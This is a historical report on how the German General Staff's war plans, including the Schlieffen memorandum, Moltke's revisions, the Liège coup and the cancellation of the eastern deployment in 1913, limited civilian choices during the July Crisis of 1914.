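# How the German General Staff's war plans limited civilian choices in July 1914

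## Who planned and who decided in Imperial Germany

Germany went to war in August 1914 with only one current plan for a European war. The General Staff, the Prussian army body that planned Germany's deployments and operations and ran field operations in wartime, had drawn it up. The plan was to send most of the army through neutral Belgium to attack France, whatever dispute had started the war. In 1914 the dispute was in the Balkans, where a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June. Historians call the weeks from the assassination to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August the July Crisis.

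Civilian ministers ran German diplomacy in July 1914. Historians still disagree about how much the army's war plan limited the ministers' choices, and how much the ministers' own decisions brought on the war. The answer depends largely on who had the right to decide what. The constitution of 1871 divided power over war among several offices, and only the Kaiser had authority over all of them.

Two chiefs of the General Staff were named Helmuth von Moltke. Moltke the Elder (1800–1891) led the Prussian armies to victory over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and stayed in office until 1888. His nephew, Moltke the Younger (1848–1916), became chief in 1906 and still held the post during the July Crisis. In this report, "Moltke" alone means the nephew.

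### The Kaiser and the chancellor

Wilhelm II, King of Prussia and German Emperor from 1888, commanded the army in peace and war. All German troops owed him unconditional obedience under Article 64 of the *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*, available in English from German History in Documents and Images. He chose the chancellor, the Prussian war minister and the chief of the General Staff without needing to consult anyone.

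In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, the historian Annika Mombauer separates what the Kaiser could do alone from what needed a second signature. His power of command (Kommandogewalt) let him act alone on training, discipline, promotions and the use of troops. He needed the chancellor's countersignature to declare war or make peace, and the signature of either the chancellor or the war minister for decisions on the army's size, equipment and supplies.

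Accounts differ on how much power the Kaiser had in practice. Mombauer calls his power extensive and almost unchecked, while *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), an entry in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes his actual influence as limited. The two judgements can be reconciled. Wilhelm II could make or end a career, and senior officers competed for his favour. But he had little patience for the work of command and gave much of his attention to parades and changes of uniform. Moltke took over the General Staff only on condition that the Kaiser interfere less in the army's manoeuvres.

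Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor from 1909, headed the civilian government and answered to the Kaiser, not to parliament. He gave instructions to the state secretaries who ran the departments, including Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary in 1914. He therefore directed foreign policy, subject to the Kaiser. The army was the one area of state activity he could hardly influence, according to 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020).

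Civilians had to take part in declaring war. Article 11 of the constitution required the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represented the governments of the German states, unless an enemy had attacked German territory or coasts. The chancellor presided over that chamber, and Prussia held 17 of its original 58 votes. Under Article 17, the laws and regulations of the Empire were valid only with the chancellor's signature, and by signing he assumed responsibility for them, according to Davis's translation in *Mr. Davis to Mr. Evarts*, an 1877 dispatch from the American envoy in Berlin.

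War plans did not need the chancellor's signature because they fell under the Kaiser's power of command. A deployment plan changed no law, raised no tax and gave no order to anyone outside the army. Formally, it was a staff's advice to its commander-in-chief on how to use troops he already commanded. According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Germany)* (2016), the chancellor had no authority over the army's strategic planning. The task of bringing soldiers and civilians together fell to the Kaiser, who had no committee beneath him to do it. Bethmann Hollweg could refuse to sign a declaration of war, at the risk of dismissal, but he had no formal right to approve or reject the plan that settled which country the army would enter first.

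### The War Ministry and the Reichstag

Civilians had much more power over the army's money and manpower than over its war plans. The Prussian War Ministry managed the army's organisation, equipment, armament and funds. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg kept their own war ministries, but the Prussian minister presented the military budget to the Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament. The General Staff told him what it wanted, and he decided which increases to ask for.

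The Prussian war minister's post was uncomfortable because he had sworn obedience to the Kaiser as a general but had to object, as a minister, to orders that conflicted with the constitution. If he could not reconcile these duties, he could only resign. Franz von Wandel, who ran one of the ministry's departments, wrote in his diary that promotion to minister would be "the death of me, physically, spiritually, morally". Mombauer counts eight war ministers in a period when there were only four chiefs of the General Staff.

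The ministry generally followed the chancellor on the size of the army. In the 1890s Germany had one and a half times France's population but a smaller standing army, because the ministry held back the expansion that the General Staff wanted. In 1911 a confrontation with France over Morocco led the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, to call for more armament himself, and large army laws followed in 1912 and 1913. 1914-1918-online takes this history as evidence that political leaders had the upper hand in armaments policy. The record supports that view, since the army got its increases when the chancellor also wanted them.

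All adult men could vote for the Reichstag's 397 members. No law, including the budget and the law fixing the army's peacetime strength, could pass without a Reichstag majority. But the Reichstag could not choose the chancellor, remove him by a vote of no confidence, or intervene in the Kaiser's command of the army. It had no vote on a declaration of war, and it was not in session when Germany declared war on Russia and then on France.

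The Reichstag did have to approve the loans that would pay for the fighting, and it did so unanimously on 4 August. By then Germany was already at war with two great powers and its troops were entering Belgium. A refusal might have cut off funding, but it could no longer have prevented the war. 1914-1918-online therefore overstates the chamber's power when it argues that a refusal would have ended the war before it began.

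### The General Staff among its rivals

The prestige of the General Staff dated from Moltke the Elder's victories. In earlier decades, all its chief's suggestions to the King had to go through the war minister. During the war of 1866, Moltke won authority to send orders directly to the troops and had only to inform the minister. In 1883 the chief of staff received a permanent right of direct access to the monarch (Immediatrecht), which let him take his plans to the Kaiser without going through the war minister or the chancellor.

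The chief of the General Staff shared the right of direct access to the Kaiser with the chancellor, the war minister, the heads of the Kaiser's military and naval cabinets, the navy's leaders and the generals commanding the army corps. The right did not guarantee a private conversation. An officer close to Alfred von Schlieffen, chief from 1891 to the end of 1905, complained after the war that Schlieffen had apparently never seen the Kaiser alone, because the war minister and the head of the Military Cabinet always sat in. Schlieffen's successor, Moltke, did see the Kaiser alone. He had served for years as one of the Kaiser's personal adjutants, and Wilhelm II made him chief of staff against the advice of the head of the Military Cabinet, who threatened to resign over it.

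Mombauer uses such cases to correct the common view that the General Staff controlled the army. Several competing authorities held powers that a modern reader might expect a general staff to have. The corps commanders trained the troops and led the debate on how they should fight. The Military Cabinet, the Kaiser's office for officers' careers, handled appointments, and a former subordinate of Moltke's complained that it had left him "only very modest influence" over them. The war minister decided which increases in men and weapons to seek. A chief of staff who interfered outside his own field could also lose his post. Alfred von Waldersee, who succeeded Moltke the Elder in 1888, used his friendship with the Kaiser to meddle in politics and weaken the War Ministry. He then criticised the Kaiser's performance at manoeuvres and was soon moved to command a corps in the provinces.

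The General Staff had largely exclusive control of strategy and the yearly mobilisation plan, and this gave it its hold on policy. Its chiefs had no such hold when they openly asked for war. Moltke the Elder pressed Chancellor Otto von Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and Schlieffen pressed for one in 1905, but the political leaders easily refused each time. (The encyclopedia entry that records these requests gives the dates of Moltke's nephew, Moltke the Younger, who was only in his twenties in 1875.) According to 1914-1918-online, the real danger to civilian control lay in the war plans themselves. A chancellor could refuse a general who asked for war, but the plans determined what kind of war Germany could fight if one came, without requiring a decision from him.

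### The alliances and the two-front problem

Since 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary had promised to help each other if Russia attacked either of them. Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance, though it stayed neutral in 1914. France and Russia opposed this group under a military convention that came into force in 1894. Each undertook to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other. Russia would also fight Germany if Italy attacked France with German support, and France would do the same if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia with German support. The two agreed to commit their forces so quickly that Germany would have to fight in the east and the west at the same time.

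Britain stood closer to France and Russia than to Germany. It had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but no treaty bound it to fight for either. Britain had, however, joined Prussia and other powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality in the 1839 Treaty of London. Germany's large-scale naval building, which began in 1898, made war with Britain more likely and took money from the army. By 1905 the General Staff was including Britain in its planning.

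The main problem for German planners was still a possible war against France and Russia together. Within a few years of the victory over France in 1871, Moltke the Elder thought such a war inevitable. Germany lay between the two and could not be strong on both frontiers at once, so its planners looked for a way to fight one enemy before the other was ready. France could assemble its army about as fast as Germany, but Russia would take longer because its reservists had to travel great distances on a thinner railway network. Schlieffen therefore planned to use nearly the whole army to defeat France quickly and then move it east.

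Germany's plan to defeat France first depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. From about 1910, German intelligence reported that Russian mobilization was getting faster. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be so strong that Germany would have little prospect of winning. The dependence on a slow Russia also made the planners impatient in a crisis, because every day that Russia prepared and Germany did not would leave less time to beat France.

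### Mobilisation and the railways

In peacetime, a European army was the framework for a much larger wartime one. Mobilisation meant calling up the reservists and putting the army on a war footing. The German constitution made every man fit for service liable to seven years in the standing army, the first three with his regiment and the next four in the reserve. A law of 1893 cut the infantry's time with the regiment to two years. On the order to mobilise, reservists reported to their depots, drew uniforms and weapons, and brought their units up to full strength. The army also had to collect hundreds of thousands of horses.

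Trains then carried the units to the frontier, where they formed into armies. German officers called this second stage the Aufmarsch, or deployment, and the deployment plan fixed in advance where each corps would gather. The constitution allowed the Empire to build railways for defence even if the state whose territory they crossed objected, and it required railway managers to obey military demands "without hesitation", in Davis's wording.

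The war plans depended on railway timetables. A single corps, with its horses, guns, ammunition and supply wagons, filled well over a hundred trains. The lines to each frontier were limited in number and in how many trains they could carry a day. Planners therefore gave every train a departure time, a route and an unloading station, so that a regiment did not arrive without its horses or a battery without its shells. To move one corps to another line, they had to find room for its trains in a schedule that was already full. Moving several armies from one frontier to the other required a new timetable, which took the railway section of the General Staff many months to write. The staff therefore revised its plan every year, and a plan that it stopped revising soon went out of date.

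In the German plan, the attack followed mobilisation without a pause, whereas other powers could mobilise and hold their armies behind the frontier while diplomats negotiated. Germany did have an alert stage before mobilisation, the state of imminent danger of war (Kriegsgefahrzustand), which the Kaiser declared on 31 July 1914. 1914-1918-online records that he also declared a state of war (Kriegszustand) at home that day, by a separate act. This was martial law under Article 68 of the constitution, and Germany was not yet at war with any other country. It brought into force a Prussian law of 1851 that gave the corps commanders executive power in their districts and authority over the local civil authorities.

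### Chronology of the July Crisis

- 28 June: Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo.
- 5–6 July: Wilhelm II and Bethmann Hollweg promised Austria-Hungary German support against Serbia, the so-called blank cheque.
- 23 July: Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a limit of 48 hours.
- 25 July: Serbia accepted most of the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations.
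- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- 29 July: Russia ordered mobilisation against Austria-Hungary only.
- 30 July: Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilisation of the Russian army, to begin the next day.
- 31 July: Germany declared the state of imminent danger of war. It gave Russia twelve hours to halt its mobilisation and asked France whether it would stay neutral.
- 1 August: Germany ordered mobilisation and declared war on Russia. France also ordered mobilisation.
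- 2 August: German troops occupied Luxembourg. That evening Germany demanded free passage for its army through Belgium.
- 3 August: Belgium refused. Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops entered Belgium, the Reichstag voted the war loans, and Britain declared war on Germany.

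## How the plan to attack France through Belgium worked

Alfred von Schlieffen left his successor, Moltke, a paper on how to fight France. It is titled "War against France" and dated December 1905, though he finished it early in 1906, after he retired. Historians call it the Schlieffen memorandum, and its popular name is the "Schlieffen Plan." The plan in force in 1914 kept Schlieffen's march through Belgium, but Moltke had changed so much else that "Schlieffen–Moltke plan" is the more accurate name.

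### Why the route ran through Belgium

According to the Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan*, Schlieffen tried to turn a two-front war against France and Russia into two one-front wars that Germany could hope to win. Moltke had other reasons for attacking France first besides Russia's slow mobilisation. In *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014), Mombauer quotes a 1909 letter in which Moltke told the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff that a quick decision against Russia was hardly possible, because holding off the French would tie down too many troops. In 1911 Moltke added that a beaten Russian army could retreat into its vast interior and prolong the war, whereas France had no large reserve of men and could hardly fight on for long after losing the first great battles.

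The French fortresses then determined the route. After its defeat in 1871, France had fortified its new border with Germany along a line from Belfort, near Switzerland, through Epinal and Toul to Verdun. In his memorandum, available in English as German History in Documents and Images' *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, Schlieffen considered ways past this line. A siege of the large fortresses would need a huge army and a lot of time, because the attackers could reach them from only one side. Troops who pushed into the gaps between them would have a fortress on either flank and might be surrounded. An attack on Nancy might draw the French out to fight, but their lines lay so close behind that a defeat would do them little harm. To go round the southern end, Germany would first have to win a campaign against Switzerland.

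That left the north, where the French fortifications between Mézières, on the Meuse, and Dunkirk, on the Channel coast, were incomplete and had hardly any troops in them. Schlieffen compared France to a large fortress and thought this was the side where an attacker could break in. To reach it, the German army had to cross Luxembourg, Belgium and the southern Netherlands, all neutral. He thought Luxembourg would do no more than protest, the Belgian army would withdraw to Antwerp, and the Dutch would come to terms because they had as much to fear from a Britain allied with France as from Germany.

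The railways made the movement much wider than Schlieffen would have liked. The direct approach was to advance through Belgium north and west of the Meuse and turn left after Namur, but so narrow a front had too few roads for the army and no railways to bring it there. Most of the troops would therefore leave their trains along a line from Metz, in German Lorraine, to Wesel, on the lower Rhine. They would then wheel left with Metz as the hinge, so the corps at the northern end had by far the longest march. Those corps had to keep getting round the French left flank and push the French army east against its own fortresses and the Swiss border. Schlieffen warned that if the French escaped south instead, the war would be endless.

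### The troops the memorandum required

An army corps had two divisions and about 40,000 men. Reserve corps had the same basic structure but older men and fewer guns. Schlieffen assigned 23 army corps and 12½ reserve corps to the great wheel. He put another 3½ army corps and 1½ reserve corps in Lorraine, east of the Moselle, to attack Nancy and hold as many French troops there as possible. This made 40½ corps in all. He then asked for at least eight more, which the army was to form after mobilisation from replacement battalions and surplus reservists. These would bring the total to at least 48½ corps, or 97 divisions.

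Much of this force would not reach the decisive battle. Schlieffen set aside five reserve corps to enclose Antwerp and doubted they would be enough. He needed more brigades to watch Liège, Namur, Lille, Dunkirk and other fortresses, and more men to guard the railways and occupy the cities. He had no army to spare for the coast. If the British landed there, the German armies would have to stop, defeat them and then resume their advance.

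Schlieffen counted on 33½ corps for the attack on the last French line, which ran along the rivers Aisne and Oise to Paris. If the French held that line, or fell back behind the Marne or the Seine, the Germans would have to go round Paris. He assigned thirteen corps to this, seven for the march and six of the new corps to close off the city on the west and south.

Schlieffen admitted that his army was too small. Whatever preparations the Germans made, he wrote, they would be "too weak to continue operations in this direction". An invading army weakens as it advances, while the defending army grows stronger. His remedy was eight extra corps, which he called the very least that duty required. He wanted them on or behind the right wing, but he did not know how many the railways could carry there. Any corps for which there was no room would have to go to another part of the front.

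The shortage was larger than eight corps. According to Foley's essay in Ehlert and colleagues, the deployment plan in force for 1905–06 provided 26 army corps and 20 reserve divisions, or 72 divisions in all. The 14 reserve corps in the memorandum would have needed 28 reserve divisions, eight more than the army had. Including the new corps, about 25 of the 97 divisions in Schlieffen's memorandum did not exist. Schlieffen knew this, and complained that France, with 39 million people, had 995 battalions in its field army while Germany, with 56 million, had only 971.

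The memorandum also leaves no troops to face Russia. Schlieffen expected the French to stay on the defensive, mainly because they could not count on effective Russian support. As Foley shows, this seemed reasonable at the time because Russia had just lost a war against Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. In June 1905 Schlieffen wrote to the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that the Russian army had lost all confidence and obedience and would probably get worse. A German observer who had accompanied it in the field sent home an equally damning report that December. The memorandum is a plan for a war against France, with Britain as a possible second enemy. It sets no deadline for victory and does not describe a transfer of troops to the east, although the usual account, which 1914-1918-online also gives, is that Schlieffen planned to destroy the French army in about forty days and then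 turn on Russia.

### What Moltke changed

Several of Moltke's comments in the margins of Schlieffen's paper later became changes to the plan. He decided to stay out of the Netherlands because he thought a hostile Dutch army would draw so many troops away from the right wing that the wing would lose its striking power. He also doubted that the war would be short, and wanted the Netherlands to remain a neutral "windpipe" through which Germany could trade if the British navy blockaded German ports. By 1911 he also reasoned that if Britain entered the war to defend Belgian neutrality, it could hardly violate Dutch neutrality by landing troops on the Dutch coast.

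He also strengthened the left wing, because intelligence reports suggested that the French would attack in Lorraine. According to Mombauer's essay in Ehlert and colleagues, the plan for 1908–09 was the first to assign a corps to the defence of upper Alsace. By 1914 two armies, with eight corps in total, were in Alsace and Lorraine. They were to stop the French forces in front of them and keep those forces from moving north.

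The two chiefs disagreed about what to do if the French came out of their fortresses. Schlieffen thought that a French invasion of southern Germany would only make his task easier, and he advised his successor to change the operation as little as possible. Moltke wrote that there was no point in marching on through Belgium with strong forces if the main French army was advancing in Lorraine. He called the march "only a means to an end" and said the Germans should attack the French army wherever they found it.

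Russia had recovered by then, and Moltke was unwilling to leave East Prussia undefended. The army that defended it in 1914 had ten divisions, according to Mario Draper's *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*.

All this left fewer troops for France than Schlieffen had asked for. The Strategy Bridge, an online strategy journal, cites the historian Terence Holmes's count of 34 corps for Moltke and 48½ for Schlieffen. Moltke's 34 corps covered the whole western front, though the journal describes them all as sweeping through Belgium. They make 68 divisions, which matches the figure for that front in 1914 given by Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army officer. Eight of the corps were in Alsace and Lorraine, which left 26 for the wheel through Belgium and Luxembourg.

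### Why sparing the Netherlands required the Liège coup

Schlieffen had planned to send his outermost corps across the Meuse north of Liège, on five roads through the strip of Dutch territory around Maastricht. Liège itself hardly mattered to him. He expected the Belgians to leave only a small garrison there and assigned two brigades of older reservists to watch it.

Once Dutch territory was out of bounds, the same troops had to enter Belgium through a gap only a few kilometres wide, between the German city of Aachen and the southern border of the Dutch province of Limburg. The First and Second Armies, some 600,000 men according to Mombauer, had to pass through it with their horses, guns and supplies. The roads and the main railway on the other side led to Liège, where a ring of twelve forts covered the crossings of the Meuse. As long as the forts held out, they would block the two largest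 German armies.

A regular siege of Liège would have taken weeks, and the Belgians would have used any delay to bring up troops and dig trenches between the forts. Moltke therefore planned to rush the town in the first days of mobilisation, before the defence was complete and before most of the German army had assembled. He explained in a letter of July 1915 that he had made this decision because Germany needed to hold Liège.

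General Otto von Emmich commanded the attacking force of six infantry brigades with cavalry and artillery. The brigades marched at close to their peacetime strength to avoid waiting for their reservists. They crossed the Belgian border on 4 August 1914, the third day of mobilisation, and attacked during the night of 5–6 August.

The Liège coup put more pressure on diplomacy than any other part of the plan. Other German troops would take about two weeks to mobilise and travel to the frontier, and a government could in principle use that time to negotiate, but the coup removed nearly all of it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016), the coup put German operations under considerable time pressure and left no room for political solutions. Moltke, not Schlieffen, was responsible for this, because his decision to keep the Netherlands out of the war made it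 necessary to attack Belgium almost at once.

### Why faster Russian mobilisation undermined the scheme

Germany had to complete the whole campaign in France while Russia was still slowly mobilising. Draper says the Germans allowed themselves forty days to finish the war in the west, which was optimistic. A General Staff map of 1911, which Zuber describes, shows the right wing reaching the Somme, in northern France, on the 31st day of mobilisation. It also shows a march round Paris, but without dates. Zuber guesses that this march would have taken at least another twenty days, and the troops would then have had to walk back to their railways before trains could take them east.

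Russia had promised France that it would act within fifteen days of mobilisation. If it did, the ten German divisions in East Prussia would be alone for nearly four weeks on the German timetable, and for five or more on Zuber's. In 1906, when Russia was at its weakest, German intelligence had estimated that Russia could still send about 25 infantry divisions against Germany.

German officers knew how little time the plan allowed. General Bruno von Mudra wrote to Moltke in November 1911 that Germany had to defeat France before the Russians crossed the middle or upper Oder in strength. The middle Oder is less than 100 kilometres from Berlin, so Mudra was prepared to see the Russians deep inside Prussia even if the plan went well.

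The General Staff had no good way to make up for the days Russia gained. The right wing could not march much faster, since its infantry went on foot. Strengthening the army in the east would have taken men from the attack on France, which was already short of them. Giving up more of East Prussia would have given Germany more time, but Moltke rejected that. When Schlieffen, long retired, argued in 1912 that the Russians would wait for the outcome in the west before marching, Moltke wrote on Schlieffen's paper that Russia and France would mobilise simultaneously. The following spring he let the alternative plan for a main offensive against Russia lapse.

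### Zuber's claim that there never was a Schlieffen Plan

In 1999 Zuber argued in the journal *War in History* that the Schlieffen memorandum had never been a German war plan. It dealt with a war on one front, although Germany expected to fight on two, and it required at least 24 divisions that did not exist. He thought that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a larger army, and that officers who wanted to explain away the defeat of 1914 later presented it as a plan that would have brought victory.

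Zuber looked for Schlieffen's real intentions in his exercises. In a war game of November and December 1905, the French attacked into Lorraine and Belgium while 33 Russian divisions invaded East Prussia. Schlieffen sent 22 divisions east by rail to join the 16 already there, destroyed the Russian armies, and began moving troops back west on day 33. By day 42 he had surrounded the main French force in the Ardennes. Zuber concluded that Schlieffen, and Moltke after him, meant to wait for the enemy to attack and then counterattack close to the German railways. If he was right, the plan could no longer be used as evidence that Germany had prepared a war of aggression.

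Holmes was the first to answer. According to Draper, he argued that the memorandum followed naturally from Schlieffen's earlier thinking and was a real plan to defeat France, even if the number of troops remained a worry. The main idea was to get around the French army with a strong right wing. Schlieffen reluctantly accepted the march around Paris in case the French held out on the Oise. Zuber replied that a plan cannot exist without the forces to carry it out.

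In an essay in Ehlert and colleagues, Foley criticizes the use of exercises as evidence of the war plan. Schlieffen held them mainly to train staff officers and often changed the situation halfway through to make it harder for one side. The reports went to every army corps with a fairly low secrecy marking, which would have been careless if they had contained the war plan. Foley makes an exception for the 1905 staff ride, which some officers later called a test of the new plan. This exception supports Zuber slightly, because in that exercise too Schlieffen responded to French attacks and did not march on Paris.

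The deployment directives are much better evidence than the exercises because they assigned real units to positions. Most of the originals are gone, but summaries survive. Foley reports two versions for 1905–06, one with all 72 divisions in the west and another with 62. In both, the army was to advance against France through Belgium and the Netherlands, and five cavalry divisions had orders to seize the bridges over the Meuse. Schlieffen therefore planned to invade the Low Countries with troops he actually had, before the memorandum could take effect.

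Gross responded to Zuber's point that the memorandum had been among the Schlieffen family's private papers and not in official files. He found a copy of the original in another general's papers, along with a letter stating that the president of the army's archive had kept the original in an iron cabinet. It had come there from the General Staff. This shows that the memorandum had official standing, but not that the staff worked from it. Moltke's own department heads said after the war that they had never seen it.

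Mombauer relied on what Moltke and others said at the time. Moltke compared his plan with Schlieffen's in letters of 1914 and 1915. In December 1912 he wrote that an offensive against France would require violating Belgian neutrality, and he did not present this as a response to a French move. After the defeat on the Marne in September 1914, a Bavarian general complained in his diary that Moltke's staff could only "turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film". So officers were writing about a plan of Schlieffen's well before the post-war writers whom Zuber accuses of inventing it.

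Part of Zuber's case has held up. The memorandum was not an order Moltke could have carried out in 1914, and Mombauer agrees that the foolproof version of the plan was a post-war invention. Historians still disagree about what Schlieffen would have done in a war on two fronts. Holmes, quoted in The Strategy Bridge, says that Schlieffen "insisted on a purely counter-offensive strategy" in that case and that Moltke misread him. The second version of the 1905–06 deployment is evidence against Holmes's reading, since it sent 62 divisions towards France and presumably kept the other ten for the east.

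In the 1914 plan, Moltke placed most of the army north of Metz to advance through Belgium and Luxembourg, and the attack on Liège was to begin whatever the French did. He kept the option of changing direction later if they invaded Lorraine. Zuber's claim that Germany planned to defend in the west conflicts with these arrangements and with the events of August 1914.

### Did Moltke weaken the right wing?

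After the war, former staff officers blamed Moltke for the defeat on the Marne. They said Schlieffen's plan would have won if Moltke had not taken troops from the right wing to protect Alsace-Lorraine and East Prussia. Mombauer regards General Wilhelm Groener as the main creator of this "Schlieffen myth". The myth persists in German History in Documents and Images, whose introduction to the memorandum states that Moltke weakened the right wing to send more troops east.

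The ratios usually cited make Moltke's reduction of the right wing look larger than it was. Schlieffen made that wing about seven times as strong as the left (35½ corps against 5), and Moltke made it only about three times as strong (26 against 8). As a share of the western army, the right wing fell from about 88 per cent to 76. Holmes denies that there was any relative reduction, and the result depends partly on where one draws the line between the wings.

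Which of Schlieffen's armies is used for the comparison matters more. Zuber supplies most of the figures for the right wing, including an estimate by Erich Ludendorff, who ran the General Staff's deployment section before the war.

| Divisions | Schlieffen memorandum | Plan in force, 1905–06 | Plan in force, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole western front | 97, about 25 of them non-existent | 72, or 62 in the second version | 68 |
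| Right wing | 82 | 54 | 52 to 54 |
| Left for the east | none | none, or 10 in the second version | 10 |

Moltke's right wing was about the same size as in the plan that Schlieffen actually had in force. It was some thirty divisions smaller than in the memorandum, but most of those missing divisions had never existed. 1914-1918-online describes the extra troops in Alsace-Lorraine as eight newly raised divisions, so they did not come from the right wing. Moltke did send two corps from the right wing to East Prussia in late August 1914, but he decided to do so only during the campaign.

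The old charge therefore fails, although Moltke could have used his eight new divisions on the right and chose not to. Holmes considers the total number of troops a more serious problem. Schlieffen had thought 48½ corps were necessary to defeat France while Russia was out of action. Moltke attempted it with 34, even though he expected Russia to attack as well.

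## The cancellation of the eastern deployment in 1913

Until the spring of 1913 the General Staff also kept a plan for sending the main German force against Russia. Officers called it the Großer Ostaufmarsch, or great eastern deployment. Moltke did not renew it for the planning year that began that April, which left only the plan to march through Belgium.

### From Moltke the Elder to the last revision

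German planners had considered attacking in the east long before they decided to attack France first. Moltke the Elder and his successor, Alfred von Waldersee, meant to divide the army between the two fronts. As Gross explains in Ehlert and colleagues, they would have fought a mobile defence in the west, supported by the German fortresses, and made limited attacks on Russia together with Austria-Hungary. They did not aim to destroy either enemy's army in one great battle, so diplomats would presumably have had to end the war.

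Schlieffen moved the main effort to the west in the early 1890s. For 1893–94 he placed sixteen army corps there and four in the east, with six reserve divisions to support them. For 1895–96 he assigned five corps to the east. A draft from about that time shows four of them gathering along the southern edge of East Prussia and advancing to the river Narew, north of Warsaw.

Schlieffen did not give up the idea of a larger eastern campaign, however. Foley credits Zuber with showing that Schlieffen kept a workable eastern deployment as the second of his yearly plans, although historians had believed he committed fully to the western offensive in 1894. Papers in the Austrian archives support Zuber. In the eastern deployment for 1901–02, the force left in the west was too weak to attack France. Schlieffen wanted to keep its corps in their garrisons until he knew where the French were heading, then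 send them by rail against a wing or flank of the French army.

Under Moltke the plan had a narrower purpose. Mombauer found that the orders for 1909–10 listed it as "Deployment II" against Russia, and the staff renewed it for four planning years in all. This version made sense only if France stayed out of the war, at least at first. Neither Mombauer nor Gross says how many corps would have deployed against Russia.

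### What a second plan cost

The planning year began on 1 April. In the previous November or December, the chief of the General Staff issued top-secret directives for the deployment, and the railway section used them to work out the train movements. Each army then had its own folder of orders. According to Ludendorff, the folder contained the transport lists, the order of battle, general instructions, information about the enemy and the allocation of headquarters.

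To maintain a second plan, the railway section had to fit the same corps into another full set of train schedules. If the army raised a new unit or moved a garrison, the planners had to correct both timetables. The army laws of 1912 and 1913 would have required many such corrections at once.

The General Staff burned the previous year's orders before issuing new ones, to stop foreign agents from obtaining them. Some copies survived because officers did not always follow the rules, and a historian at the army's archive later made shorthand notes from the eastern plan of 1912. But nobody could count on finding a complete set. By the summer of 1914 the eastern timetable was more than a year out of date, and officers had probably burned most of the orders that went with it.

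The eastern deployment lapsed in April 1913, but if Moltke kept to the usual planning schedule, he had already left it out of the directives he issued at the end of 1912. The First Balkan War was then under way, and Austria-Hungary and Russia were disputing Serbia's gains. Moltke therefore probably dropped his plan for an eastern war during a crisis that could have led to one.

### Moltke's reasons

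Moltke cancelled the eastern deployment mainly because he expected France to fight. The orders for 1913–14 stated that, "in view of the French mood", Germany could not count on a war with Russia or Britain alone. In his notes on Schlieffen's paper of 28 December 1912, Moltke likewise expected Russia and France to mobilise together even if the war began between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Mombauer presents this expectation as what led him to scrap the plan. If planning followed its usual calendar, the notes came slightly too late to have prompted the decision, but they are evidence of his thinking that winter.

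The Foreign Office had once been less certain that France would fight. Moltke recalled in 1914 that in "the early years" its officials had told him France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. He had replied that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany would have to declare war on France immediately. A German attack would have removed any chance of French neutrality.

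A sound military argument supported the cancellation. If the main German army was in the east and France then entered the war, a much smaller force would have to hold the western frontier until help arrived. Moltke could not rely on a French promise to stay out, since the French government might change its mind once the German corps were far away.

Moltke also thought that Germany could not beat Russia quickly. He had told his Austro-Hungarian counterpart so in 1909, and on 21 December 1912 he wrote to Bethmann Hollweg that an offensive war in Russia would be "without a foreseeable end". Germany needed a quick victory mainly because it expected to fight on two fronts, which weakens this argument against the eastern deployment. The plan was meant for a war in which France stayed neutral, and a slow campaign in Russia would then have been much less dangerous.

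Georg von Waldersee, a nephew of the former chief and one of Moltke's senior officers, wrote in September 1914 that he too had favoured a single deployment, because Germany could be strong in only one place and had to avoid "half measures". According to Mombauer, he also explained that the staff hoped dropping the eastern plan would prevent politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of war in the west.

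If Waldersee was right, the General Staff cancelled the eastern deployment partly so that civilians could not choose it. His account is serious evidence because he said he had taken an active part in drawing up the deployment plan. But he was writing after the war had begun, and Mombauer cites no similar statement by Moltke himself. Moltke's expectation that France would fight is enough to explain the decision without this motive.

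Dropping the plan also saved the staff a great deal of work. That may have made the decision easier, but neither Mombauer nor Gross reports that Moltke or his officers gave it as a reason.

### Who knew of the decision

Moltke did not need the chancellor's consent to drop a deployment plan. The essays by Mombauer and Gross in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues cite no document in which he told the Kaiser or the chancellor that he was dropping the eastern deployment, and they record no approval or objection from either man.

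Bethmann Hollweg did know the general scheme. In the memorandum of 21 December 1912, Moltke told him that Germany would always have to fight on several fronts and could only ever take the offensive against France. Bethmann Hollweg could have concluded from this that the army had little use for an eastern plan. But Mombauer quotes no passage in which Moltke mentioned that such a plan existed or that he was about to let it lapse.

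After the war Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichsarchiv, the state archive preparing the official history, that he had known of the deployment plan for a two-front war long before 1914, though he could not say since when. Jagow said much the same. These statements do not settle whether they knew of the cancellation, because they could have known how the army meant to fight France and Russia together without knowing that it had stopped preparing for a war with Russia alone.

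The Kaiser had taken the western offensive for granted for years. During the crisis of 1908–09 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, he remarked that "in order to march against Moscow Paris must first be taken". In March 1909 he told the Saxon war minister that he would mobilise the entire army against France as soon as France showed signs of helping Russia against Austria-Hungary. He was therefore unlikely to object to a plan that began in the west. But he had made the attack conditional on France showing signs of helping Russia, and after April 1913 the army had no plan for what to do if France did nothing. His demand on 1 August 1914 that the army turn east suggests that he did not know this or had not understood what it meant.

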